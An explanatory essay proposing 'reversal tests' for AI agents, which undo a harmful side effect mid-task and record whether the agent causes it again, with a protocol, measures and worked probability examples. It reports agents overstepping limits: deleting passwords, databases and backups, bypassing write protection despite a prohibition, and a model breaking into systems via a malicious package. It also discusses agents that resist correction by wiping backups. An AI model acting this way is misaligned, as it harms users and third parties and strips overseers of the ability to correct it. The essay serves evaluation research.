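# Whether an AI agent restores a harmful outcome after people reverse it

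## What is a reversal test, and what is it meant to tell apart?

A reversal test is an experiment on an AI agent that has caused harm during a task. People undo the harm while the agent is still working, leave it everything it needs to finish, and record what it does next. The test is meant to tell whether the agent's behaviour aims at the harm or caused it only in pursuit of something else. If the harm was not the aim, the agent has no reason to cause it again when it can finish without doing so. The result can mislead, because an agent may repeat a harmful act out of confusion, or refrain only because it never saw the repair.

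*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that takes in information, reasons over it with some autonomy, and acts toward goals a user has specified. Today that is usually a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one to delete a file, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next command. That text is the model's context, and an agent can respond to a repair only if some sign of the repair appears there.

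### The deleted archive

Suppose an agent produces a company's nightly reports. One night the disk is full and the report won't save. The agent looks for something large and deletes another team's archive, and the report goes out.

The operator notices the deletion while the agent is still working and recovers the archive from a backup. The operator puts the copy on a second disk, which the agent can also reach, so the other team has its data back and the first disk still has room for the agent's reports. If the operator had put the archive back in its old place, the first disk would have been full again, and a second deletion would show little more than that the agent needed space for its reports.

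From here the agent might do any of four things:

1. It comes across the copy and leaves it alone.
2. It carries on with the reports and never notices the copy.
3. It deletes the copy.
4. It deletes the copy and also takes away the operator's ability to put it back, for instance by wiping the backup or revoking the operator's access to the second disk.

The operator's repair is a *reversal*, an action by people that undoes a change the agent made, while the agent is still working. *Restoration* is the agent bringing the reversed outcome about again. The term always refers to the agent, so in this example it means the agent deleting the copy, not the operator putting the file back. Because a language model may act differently from one run to the next, the measure of interest is the restoration rate, the share of test runs in which the agent restores the reversed outcome. An agent that also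 wipes the backup is *resisting further correction*, which means acting to stop people from reversing the outcome again or to make them withdraw the reversal.

Inspecting the disks alone can't show whether the agent saw the copy and left it there or never saw it, because the copy is still there in both cases. Only an agent that saw the copy passed up a chance to delete it. The log of the agent's commands helps, since an agent that listed the contents of the second disk had the copy's name in its context. But the agent may still not have realized what the name referred to. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes an agent that observes a scratch it made on a wall without being aware that the scratch is undesirable.

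### What the agent was after

The loss of the archive is a *side effect*, a change the agent made that was not part of its task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents overstep by giving four commercial and open-source agents harmless jobs with something fragile nearby. In one job, the agent was casually asked to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old settings file that held the only copy of a system's passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the passwords. Over about 7,500 runs, the rate of overstepping ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on the product and the model it used.

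Such counts don't show what the agent was aiming at. *Sought harm* is harm that the agent's behaviour aims at, either for its own sake or as a means to its goal. *Incidental harm* results from the agent's behaviour without being what the behaviour aims at. In the archive example, the harm is that another team loses its data. This harm is incidental if the agent needed disk space and the archive happened to be the largest thing it found. It is sought as an end if the agent's behaviour aims at getting rid of the archive for its own sake, perhaps because training left it with a disposition to purge any old data it finds. The loss could be a means if the setup also included a script that compares each new report with the archived figures and rejects those that disagree. Reports would then pass more easily if the archive didn't exist on any disk, so an agent whose only goal is to get its reports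 accepted would have a reason to delete the copy too.

Philosophers distinguished intended harm from foreseen side effects long before anyone needed the distinction for software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* begins its history with Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The best-known modern version is Michael Bratman's, which The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes at length. Terror Bomber bombs a school so that the children's deaths will demoralise the enemy. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will also destroy the school next door. The children die in both cases, but only Terror Bomber's plan depends on their deaths. Bratman was less interested in which pilot acts permissibly than in the everyday psychology behind the distinction. A reversal test likewise concerns what an agent's behaviour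 aims at, not whether it is moral.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes intended outcomes from foreseen side effects in a way that can be applied to machines. On its first and simplest definition, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it, even though he knew it would burn. (The law is sometimes stricter and counts near-certain side effects as indirectly intended.) By the same test, the nightly-report agent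 intended to free space, not to destroy the archive. It would have no reason to delete anything if it were guaranteed free space, but it would still have a full disk if the archive were going to vanish in some other way that freed no space.

Means count as intended under this definition. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee by getting the beans, working the espresso machine and resisting anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives. The robot intends each of these steps, because it could skip any step that was certain to happen anyway.

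An old objection to this distinction is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to the chosen means that it seems arbitrary to call them unintended. The agent meant to delete the archive to make room, and on the first night the deletion and the other team's loss were a single event, so it is unclear whether one can say that it aimed at the first but not the second. Philosophers have not agreed on how to draw the line by analysis, but an experimenter can separate the two and observe what the agent does. With the copy on the second disk, the space is free and the data exists, so the agent's next move can depend on one without the other.

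A more obvious way to find out what an agent was after is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) sorts harmful runs by whether this reasoning shows signs that the harm was a goal rather than a slip. This takes little effort and will often give the right answer, but it relies heavily on the model's account of itself. In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. It explained that the models seemed to have believed they were in a simulation, since their reasoning repeatedly referred to one. By September, after editing the evidence in the transcripts and re-running the models from there, it had concluded that the reasoning was biased toward that belief, and that it should not have made such strong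 claims based on what Claude said. Like those re-runs, a reversal test involves changing the situation and observing what the agent does.

### Repairing the damage

Sought and incidental harm call for different remedies. If the loss of the archive was incidental, the operator can restore the archive and prevent another loss with a larger disk or a clearer instruction. If the agent's behaviour aims at the loss, restoring the archive will seem to work only until the agent finds the copy and deletes it, and by then the operator may have stopped checking. In that case, the operator would need to remove the agent's access or stop using the agent.

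There is some evidence that plain instructions prevent much of the overstepping. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on paired prompts that differed only in whether they said what it had permission to touch. It overstepped in none of the runs with that passage and in 17.1% of the runs without it. This is roughly what one would expect from an agent that had misjudged its remit and had no particular interest in the files.

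Instructions don't always suffice, however. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, gave three models a feature to build that required a change to a write-protected file. When explicitly told not to get round such protections, two of the models stopped entirely, but the third, Kimi K3, continued to get round them. Lim and Neo class this as overeagerness, meaning surprising and sometimes reckless action in the service of the user's own goal, as distinct from scheming or sabotage, where a model works toward goals of its own. Kimi K3 still needed to edit the locked file to finish the feature, so its persistence is consistent with caring only about the feature. Testing whether it would also remove the protection from a file it no longer needed to edit would require restoring the protection after the feature was done.

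A reversal test also requires an outcome that people can reverse. Wang and colleagues, who collected 695 incidents, write that reversal "depends on what the action left intact". In one incident, a coding agent on a routine job took about nine seconds to delete the production database of a company called PocketOS and every backup on the same storage volume. Google's Antigravity agent, asked to clear one project's cache, wiped an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. In the archive example, the test is possible only because the operator has a backup.

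### Grave harm without grave aims

Nothing in the PocketOS case suggests that the agent was trying to destroy the company's data. A total loss can be incidental, or even the result of a plain bug. *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn* (Habbe, 2026) reports that a developer wanted to clear junk that was taking up disk space, and the developer's AI assistant erased 700 gigabytes. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a "variable collision", which roughly means that one name in a program ends up standing for two different things.

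The incidents that Anthropic reviewed in September were worse and harder to classify. In one, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of secret text from a practice target. A misconfiguration had left the exercise connected to the internet, and the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. It called the behaviour reckless, meaning a "willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". Strictly, the break-in was sought harm, since it was the model's means of getting the secret text. But if Anthropic is right about the motive, a model that already had the text would have had no reason to break in again, and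 people could have corrected the damage by ordinary means.

Severity is therefore a poor guide to what an agent intended, but people still use it. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. An engineer who has just lost a database is thus in a bad position to judge whether the agent meant to cause the loss. A finding that the harm was incidental should not end the inquiry either. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the danger from an earlier model, counts actions that raise the risk of future harm, whether the model intended to raise it or did so as a side effect of a misaligned action. It excludes only honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people.

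An agent can seek a harm without having a large goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out the best-known argument for catastrophic risk from AI, which concerns highly capable agents whose objectives give them a reason to seek power over humans. An agent that deletes the archive every time people restore it may have no such reason. It might aim only to keep that one file deleted, and be indifferent to whether it is still running tomorrow.

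That last possibility calls for two terms. *Outcome defence* is acting to keep or regain a state of the world, whether or not anything threatens the agent. Deleting the recovered copy is outcome defence, because the operator changed the archive but not the agent. *Self-preservation* is acting to keep oneself running or unmodified, whether or not any task outcome is at risk. If the operator scheduled the agent for replacement after its last report was done, and the agent disabled the replacement script, that would be self-preservation, because no task outcome was at risk. An order to shut down halfway through a report threatens both the agent and the report, so an agent that ignores the order might be protecting either.

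## Why would restoring an outcome be evidence that the agent seeks it?

An agent that sought an outcome has a reason to bring it about again after people reverse it, while one that caused it incidentally usually has none. Restoration is therefore more likely if the agent sought the outcome, which makes it evidence that the agent did. This evidence is weaker if agents often restore outcomes for other reasons, and experiments on wasps and beavers show how easily that can happen.

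### Goals and disturbances

The best-known modern statement of the idea is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which proposed studying purpose by looking only at what goes into an object and what comes out. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. That work got Wiener thinking about systems that act to reduce the distance between a current state and a goal.

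"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes a roulette wheel as designed to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement doesn't tend toward any final condition. If someone sets it ten minutes fast, it stays ten minutes fast. A torpedo that homes in on its target does have a final condition, and it gets there by negative feedback, meaning that the remaining distance to the target determines what the torpedo does next. When the target ship turns, the torpedo turns after it.

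Not all purposeful behaviour corrects itself as it goes. A frog strikes at a fly too quickly for feedback from its nerves to adjust the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues still classed the strike as purposeful, although the frog would miss if the fly moved at the last moment. An AI agent that writes one long script and runs it without reading the results is in a similar position. It may well be seeking an outcome, but a change made while the script is running won't reveal that.

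In *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*, the philosopher Ernest Nagel (1977) used two marks of goal-directed behaviour, persistence and plasticity. A system is persistent if it compensates when something pushes it off course. It is plastic if it can reach the same end by different routes or from different starting points. Persistence alone is too broad a test, because a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after every push and nobody thinks it is trying to get there. Nagel excluded such cases by requiring that the disturbance and the response be able to vary independently. The marble fails this requirement because the push that displaces it also fixes the force that brings it back.

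Neither account requires the system to want anything the way a person does. Both are about what behaviour is directed at, and "sought harm" here means only that the behaviour was directed at harm. By these standards, an agent that deletes a recovered archive has shown persistence. If it found that it lacked permission to delete the copy and overwrote it with zeros instead, it would also have shown plasticity, and the case that its behaviour was directed at destroying the archive would be stronger.

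### Powers's test for the controlled variable

We can know that a system has a goal without knowing which one. A torpedo that steers by engine noise will follow a ship, but it will also follow a decoy that makes the same noise. William Powers, who applied control engineering to psychology, developed a procedure for finding out what a system is keeping steady. In a 1978 article, he placed himself among those who had tried to deal with inner purposes, a group that included Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. He put B. F. Skinner, who held that outside forces give a mechanism its apparent direction, at one extreme and Abraham Maslow, who wrote of people moved by "higher" motivations, at the other.

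The procedure is easiest to follow with a heated room on a cold day:

1. Guess the variable. Perhaps the heating system keeps the temperature of the room steady.
2. Disturb it, for instance by opening a window.
3. Predict how far the variable would move if nothing opposed the disturbance. Suppose the room would cool by 8 degrees if the heating stayed as it was.
4. See whether something cancels the change. If the room does cool by 8 degrees, the guess was wrong. If it cools by only half a degree, something is working against the open window.
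5. Check that the system senses the variable and that its own actions do the cancelling. A neighbour might have shut the window.

To work out the fourth step, suppose that for every degree the room falls below its setting, the heating adds enough warmth to raise it by G degrees. Let D be the drop without control and x the actual drop. The heating puts back Gx degrees, so x = D − Gx, which gives x = D / (1 + G). With no control, G is zero and the room loses the full 8 degrees. With G at 15, it loses half a degree. A well-controlled variable therefore hardly seems to react to disturbances, and an observer who watched only the thermometer might conclude that the window made no difference.

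The fifth step can show that the guess is wrong even after the others have supported it. Suppose the thermostat's sensor is in the hallway and someone shines a hot lamp on it. The heating switches off and the room goes cold. The system had been keeping the sensor's temperature steady, and the room had stayed warm because its temperature normally rises and falls with the sensor's.

The psychologist Richard Marken based a series of experiments on this test. He let the surroundings disturb the variable so that he could watch a person hold it steady, whereas most experimenters try to hold unwanted conditions constant. The forewords to his books also recommend the approach because it yields findings about individuals, while most psychology reports group averages. Restoration rates are averages too. A rate of 40% might mean that an agent restores the outcome in four runs out of ten under any conditions,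 or that it does so in eight out of ten with one wording of the task and never with another.

In a reversal test, the variable usually has only two values, since the lost data either exists or doesn't. The people running the test disturb it by recovering the data. If nothing opposes them, the data stays recovered. If it disappears again, the log should show whether the agent had read about the recovered copy and whether its own command removed it. This follows Powers's steps but applies only one disturbance, whereas Powers would have applied many, of different sizes and in different directions.

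### The wasp and the cricket

Biologists were disturbing animals in this way well before 1943. To feed her young, a female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket with a sting and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it on the threshold, goes inside to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, she drags it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again. In the best-known account, an experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

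Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter used the story to show that behaviour which looks intelligent can be a mindless routine, which Hofstadter called "sphexish". In *The Sphex story*, Fred Keijzer (2013) traced the sources and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. Henri Fabre, who reported the experiment in 1879, saw one wasp repeat the routine forty times. He then tried another colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp on three days, and she stopped making the extra inspection after four, four and seven rounds. A popular biology book of 1931 described both Fabre's forty trials and the Peckhams' result. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, who appears to have taken the story from that book, left out the Peckhams' result in 1963, and cognitive scientists then copied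 his version.

In the largest trial that Keijzer describes, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 different spots around the nest. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all 15 times, ten stopped repeating it, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was an adaptation to prey that gets stuck when the wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner had earlier noticed that some digger wasps use the trip inside to turn round, so they can't skip it.

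Dragging the cricket back forty times shows persistence, but it doesn't show what the wasp is seeking. A wasp trying to get food into the burrow would drag the cricket back, but so would one that automatically drags prey when it is at a distance and inspects the burrow when prey is on the threshold. Teschner's wasp number 91 is better evidence of a goal. She was nesting on a steep slope, and six times her caterpillar slid away before she could turn and grab it. On the seventh attempt she gripped it in the middle instead of at the front, hauled it above the entrance and held it with her legs while she turned. She changed her method to reach the same end, which is what Nagel meant by plasticity.

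### Beavers and the sound of water

The sound of running water seems to prompt beavers to build, so a beaver that repairs a broken dam may not be seeking the outcome it restores. According to Gizmodo's *How to Manipulate a Beaver*, the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson raised young beavers apart from their parents and released them into running water, where they built dams using the same techniques as their parents. In still water, or water slow enough to be silent, they burrowed into the mud and built nothing. When he played a recording of running water through a loudspeaker, they built on top of it. Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build* adds that they did this even on a dry concrete floor, and that a silent leak through a clear pipe interested them less than the noise.

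Normally, a breach in a dam lets water out and makes a noise, so repairing it both saves the pond and stops the noise. Wilsson's loudspeaker separated the two, as the lamp separates the sensor's temperature from the room's. An observer who only ever broke dams could not have told the following two kinds of beaver apart:

| Situation | A beaver that aims to hold back water | A beaver that responds only to the sound |
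|---|---|---|
| A leak it can hear | repairs it | repairs it |
| A recording on a dry floor | does nothing | builds over the loudspeaker |
| A silent leak it can see | repairs it | leaves it alone |

Hartman (1975), in *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow*, studied a single young beaver. It did not respond systematically to changes in water level, but it went to great lengths to avoid flowing water. When Hartman separated the sound of flowing water from the flow itself, the beaver avoided the sound. This comes close to Powers's test, although the beaver responded by avoiding the sound rather than by building.

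Wild beavers fit the right-hand column less well. Żurowski (1992), in *Building activity of beavers*, recorded 27 dams at 17 sites in Polish lake country. Only one site had water that a person could hear before the dam was built. He never saw beavers building dams along the Krutynia river, where branches and other obstacles made the water noisy. Farmers regularly destroyed dams on drainage ditches, and the beavers quite often rebuilt them in autumn. On one brook, spring floods kept washing away a dam that gave the beavers access to fresh winter food. They rebuilt it three times, twice in a different place.

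Żurowski concluded that beavers build mainly for safety, and suggested that the sound of water may tell them that a dam is damaged. P. B. Richard also believed that sound does much to trigger and steer building. But Richard's *Le gite du castor du Rhone (Castor fiber)* says that the beaver keeps repairing its shelter and adapting it to the season, the water level and the number of occupants. The loudspeaker shows that sound can be enough to start the building, but even if sound sets off a routine, the beaver may well adjust what it builds to its needs.

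An AI agent could have a routine of this sort too. Suppose it deletes any very large file it finds when it lists a disk. It would delete the recovered archive every time, and the operator might reasonably suspect that it was targeting the archive's data. Repeating the same recovery, even forty times, would not show whether the agent was responding to the data or to the file's size. The operator could instead put the data back as a thousand small files and leave an unrelated large file beside them. An agent that deletes only the large file is responding to size. If it tracks down the small ones, its behaviour is directed at the data.

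### How much should one restoration change the estimate?

The strength of the evidence depends on a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability that the agent would restore the outcome if it sought the harm, divided by the probability that it would do so if the harm was incidental. Multiplying the prior odds that the agent sought the harm by this ratio gives the new odds.

The numbers that follow are invented to show the calculation, and no one has measured them. Suppose that before the test there is a 10% chance that the harm was sought. Suppose also that agents restore the outcome in 70% of cases where they sought it and in 5% of cases where they didn't. The likelihood ratio is 70 divided by 5, or 14. The odds start at 1 to 9 and become 14 to 9, a probability of about 61%. Counting 1,000 imaginary cases gives the same answer, with 100 of sought harm and 900 of incidental harm:

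| What happens | Sought | Incidental | Share that is sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent restores the outcome | 70 | 45 | about 61% |
| The agent restores it, and mistakes raise the 5% to 35% | 70 | 315 | about 18% |
| The agent does not restore it (with the 5% rate) | 30 | 855 | about 3% |

In the second row, agents that seek the harm restore it as often as before, but more of the other agents restore it by mistake, so the likelihood ratio drops from 14 to 2. At a ratio of 14, a restoration made it more likely than not that the agent seeks the harm, but at 2 this is still fairly unlikely. Anyone interpreting a reversal test therefore needs an estimate of how often agents with no interest in the outcome restore it anyway.

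The starting probability also matters. If only 1% of such harms are sought, one restoration raises the probability that the harm was sought to about 12%, even with the low rate of mistakes. That may justify a closer look at the agent, but not the conclusion that it sought the harm.

A second restoration can be strong evidence that the agent seeks the outcome, or no evidence at all. If an agent's chance of restoring the outcome in the second trial doesn't depend on what happened in the first, another factor of 14 applies and the probability rises from 61% to about 96%. But an agent with a fixed routine will do the same thing whenever it meets the same cue. If every agent that restored the outcome once does so again, the count remains 70 to 45 and the second trial adds no information. Fabre's forty repetitions have this problem. The second trial provides more evidence if it removes a likely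 cause of the mistake, as the small files do for an agent that responds to size.

### Ends, means and missed chances

Restoration alone can't show whether an agent wanted the harm for its own sake or as a means to something else. Both count as intended under Ward and colleagues' definition, and both give the agent a reason to act again after a reversal. Żurowski's beavers rebuilt the dam on the brook while it gave them access to winter food, but beavers that valued dams for their own sake would have rebuilt it too.

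Restoration doesn't show whether an agent wants a harm as an end or as a means if agents restore both kinds at the same rate. Suppose that in 100 cases of sought harm, 20 agents want the harm as an end and 80 want it as a means, and that 70% of each group restore it. Then 14 of the first group and 56 of the second restore the harm, so the first group makes up a fifth of the restorations, the same share as it had of the original cases. To separate the groups, an experimenter has to make the harm useless as a means and see whether the agent still causes it. Suppose a script checks an agent's reports against old figures, and the agent deletes the figures. The experimenter could switch off the script and make sure the agent knows. An agent that deleted the figures only to get its reports accepted would then have no reason to delete them again.

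If an agent may not have noticed a reversal, leaving it alone is weaker evidence that the agent didn't seek the harm. Suppose the rates of 70% and 5% hold only for agents that notice, and half of the agents in each group never do. The rates fall to 35% and 2.5%. Their ratio is still 14, so a restoration is as informative as before. But of the 1,000 cases, 65 of sought harm and about 878 of incidental harm now end without a restoration. Without a restoration, the probability that the harm was sought therefore falls from 10% to only about 7%, compared with about 3% if every agent had noticed. If no agent notices, it stays at 10%. It also stays at 10% for an agent that notices the copy but can't delete it, unless the agent tries and the log records the attempt.

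## How can people undo the harm without undoing the task?

People can undo a harm without undoing the task if they restore what the agent destroyed in a way that leaves the agent no worse off. This is possible only when the harm can be separated from the benefit it brought. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that reverses a harmful side effect mid-task and counts how often the agent causes it again. Searches of arXiv and the general web found none, but they did not cover news sites or forums. Researchers have tried most of the parts of such an experiment separately, and a laboratory could combine them.

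### Why the benefit has to stay

In the archive example, people have to restore the archive to the second disk, because even an agent that only needs space would delete it again from the full one.

The test with the second disk doesn't rule out that the agent deletes any large file it finds. To check for this, the operator also needs to test the agent with a file whose loss would harm nobody.

| What the operator puts back | An agent that needs space | An agent that aims at the loss | An agent that deletes any large file |
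|---|---|---|---|
| The archive, on the full disk | deletes it | deletes it | deletes it |
| The archive, on the second disk | leaves it | deletes it | deletes it |
| A harmless file of the same size, on the second disk | leaves it | leaves it | deletes it |

### A protocol

With the archive as the harm, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Fill the first disk and give the agent the report job. Don't mention the archive or suggest deleting anything.
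2. Wait for the agent to delete the archive. Count the runs in which it frees space some other way, but take them no further.
3. Save the contents of both disks, the permissions and the agent's context.
4. Copy the archive to the second disk. Check that the archive opens and that a report still saves.
5. Make sure that a sign of the copy reaches the agent's context, for example by having the job list both disks before each report.
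6. Let the agent continue, with several more reports to write.
7. Log every command. If the agent deletes the copy, put it back again, up to a limit fixed in advance.
8. Go back to the saved state and repeat under a different condition.

The agent has to cause the harm unprompted because an agent that deletes a file on request may delete it again out of obedience.

Saving the state lets testers compare conditions fairly. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* to test whether an agent doing simulated household tasks benefits from a fresh look at its surroundings. They split a run in two at a chosen moment and gave the fresh look to only one branch. Both branches had the same history, surroundings, model and settings, so any difference in the outcome came from the fresh look. They had the model always choose its most probable next word, so one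 run per branch was enough. Testers who want a restoration rate would instead let the model's choices vary and run each branch many times.

The testers should make the repair themselves, because if the agent did it, a missing archive might only mean that the repair had failed. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reports that even the strongest agents it covers have a limited ability to return a computer to an earlier state, and it puts the average success rate of one open-source model, EvoCUA-32B, below 1%.

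An agent can also look harmless because it is unable to do the harm. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure to reach a goal may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of the goal. To check for this, testers can tell the agent to delete the copy in a separate run. If it can't, then its leaving the copy alone in the real test isn't evidence that it is harmless.

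A sign of the repair may also come too late, or appear where the agent never looks. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by changing code at the moment the agent opened the relevant part, and sending a message with the change.

### Finding harms to reverse

Researchers can take some of the harms they study from *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 150 harmless-looking coding tasks that agents often complete while damaging something else. Chen and colleagues started with existing tasks that had an automatic test of success. A model changed the wording of each task slightly, without requesting the harm, and wrote a second test to detect the harm. An agent then tried the task without seeing either test. If the agent did not both succeed and cause the harm, the model revised the wording and the harm test, for up to five attempts in all. This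 produced 1,046 cases, from which Chen and colleagues kept the 150 that other models rated best.

Chen and colleagues then tested frontier agents, which completed about 95% of the tasks. In 58.2% of all runs, the agents both completed the task and caused the harm. That figure is a poor guide to ordinary work, because the researchers selected tasks in which an agent had already caused harm. This selection is useful for a reversal test because, at the average rate, about 70 runs would produce 40 harmful ones.

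Running both tests after the repair, before the agent continues, would also show whether the repair removed the harm and kept the benefit. The success test should still pass, and the harm test should detect no harm. If the harm test detects the harm again later, the testers can search the log for the command that caused it.

One task shows how a natural repair can fail this check. The user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another without adding the same material again on later runs. The agent meets the second requirement by emptying the source file. If the testers refilled that file, the next run would add the material a second time, and the agent would have a good reason to empty the file again. The testers could instead save the lost text under another name, where the script won't read it. The harm test would then have to look for the text under the new name.

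Another possible source is BackBench, which *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced to measure how well agents clean up after harm. Its 50 tasks start on a Linux desktop where something has already gone wrong. They cover loss of access to a system, financial harm, damaged data, deliberate misuse and security breaches. Each category has four to six starting states, and each state appears twice, once with a 15-step limit and once with a 50-step limit, so the tasks cover only about 25 different harms.

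In one of them, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information to a company-wide chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. Testers could delete the public message and post the spreadsheet in the private channel. The accounting team would then have the spreadsheet, so delivering it could not be the agent's reason for posting it publicly again. In a real company, colleagues might already have read the message, but BackBench uses a mock chat program, so testers can fully undo the harm.

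BackBench would need some changes before it could serve as a reversal test. Its agents start after the harm is done and must repair it, so testers would have to write tasks in which an agent might cause the harm itself. Li and colleagues had people compare pairs of recovery plans and had no automatic test for whether the harm was gone. When two people judged the same pair, they agreed only slightly more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A laboratory should therefore decide what counts as undoing each harm before it runs the test.

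### What to compare

Several features of a reversal could change how an agent responds to it. Testing every combination of five two-way features would take 32 conditions, or 1,280 runs at 40 runs each, and some combinations would make no sense. Changing one feature at a time from a single baseline is simpler and takes 240 runs, 40 for the baseline and 40 for each of the five variations. In the baseline, the copy is on the second disk, a message from the storage team mentions that they restored it, and nobody tells the agent what to do about it.

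**Benefit withdrawn.** The archive goes back on the first disk, so the reports no longer fit. An agent that deletes the archive to free space should do so much more often here than in the baseline. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) found a similar pattern in *Instrumental Choices*, which tested ten models on office-style computer tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, the agent had to cover a shortfall in its team's cloud budget and could take credits from another team. When the rules allowed a shortcut, agents took it in about 8% of runs if it helped and about 0.5% if it didn't. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the use of forbidden shortcuts from 4 runs in 210 to 37. These agents mostly took shortcuts as a means to an end, and keeping the benefit in place is supposed to filter out that behaviour.

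In a silent reversal, the copy of the archive appears in the list of files without any message. Announcing the repair makes the agent more likely to notice it, but also reveals that someone wants the archive. If an agent deletes the copy only when nobody announces it, the agent may not have realised that a person put it there.

In this variant, the message attributes the copy's return to a faulty synchronisation job instead of the storage team. Deleting a file that reappeared by mistake can be ordinary housekeeping, so a deletion here is weaker evidence than one that overrides the storage team. If the agent deletes the copy equally often in both cases, the storage team's decision apparently doesn't affect whether it deletes the copy.

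**An instruction to leave it.** The message adds that the copy must stay, which rules out many innocent explanations if the agent deletes it. In Lim and Neo's test with the write-protected file, an explicit prohibition stopped two models but not Kimi K3. If the agent obeys, the testers learn little about what it would have done without the instruction, so this condition can't replace the baseline.

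**A harmless change.** The testers set up the same situation with a file whose loss hurts nobody, let the agent delete it, and restore it in the same way. This measures how often the agent redoes a change for reasons unrelated to harm. That base rate may be high. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) found that agents often get stuck repeating an incorrect action. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a finding that frontier agents repeated a change in 56–74% of cases where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

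A disposable cache would be easy to arrange as the harmless file, but it would be a poor match for the archive because a careful agent might delete the cache twice as junk while leaving the archive alone. The base rate of repeat deletion would then be too high and could hide a real interest in deleting the archive. A better match would be a second archive of the same size that the other team also keeps elsewhere.

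### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it in the archive example |
|---|---|
| Restoration rate | The share of runs in which the agent deletes the copy |
| Steps until restoration | The number of commands from when the copy first appears in the agent's context to when the agent deletes it |
| Cost accepted | What the agent gives up to delete the copy, such as time or an on-time report |
| Number of rounds | How many times the agent deletes the copy if the testers keep putting it back |
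| Escalation | Whether the agent also acts to prevent another repair, for instance by wiping the backup |

The restoration rate should include every run where the testers made the repair. A second rate can cover only the runs where the log shows the agent had read about the copy. Reporting only the second rate could mislead, because an agent looking for the archive may be more likely to find it.

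The average number of steps before deletion leaves out the runs in which the agent never deletes the copy. If the agent deletes it after three steps in 2 of 40 runs and never in the other 38, "three steps on average" makes the behaviour sound much more common than it is. A clearer measure is the share of all runs in which the agent has deleted the copy by step 5, by step 20 and by the end.

The most informative measure may be how much extra work or delay an agent accepts to delete the copy. The testers could make the copy read-only, so that deleting it takes an extra command, or make deletion so slow that the next report will be late. If an agent misses the report's deadline because it was deleting a file the report doesn't need, it probably isn't deleting the file for the sake of the report. It may still be confused, so the testers should make the harmless file just as hard or slow to delete.

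Three rounds would be a reasonable limit. *MIRAGE-Bench* treats three repetitions of an action as beyond normal human trial and error. But an agent stuck in a loop can easily reach three, so each round should change something that might have triggered the deletion, such as the file's name or size. The testers should also decide beforehand which actions count as escalation, and asking the storage team why the file has returned should not be one of them.

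Comparing the disks before and after the agent continues will catch most deletions, but it will miss an agent that deletes the copy and then puts it back. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), which studies what agents do after an error interrupts them, records separately whether the agent took a harmful action and whether any damage remained at the end. By those measures, this agent would have taken a harmful action but left no damage.

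Automatic scores also need checking against the logs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues scored shortcuts mainly from the final state of each system, then reviewed the 86 runs they had counted as positive. In 83 of those runs, the review supported the interpretation that the agent had taken a shortcut to complete its task.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the agent deletes the archive again in 12 of 40 runs (30%) and the harmless file in 3 of 40 (7.5%), a difference of 22.5 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but a small laboratory could easily run a test of this size.

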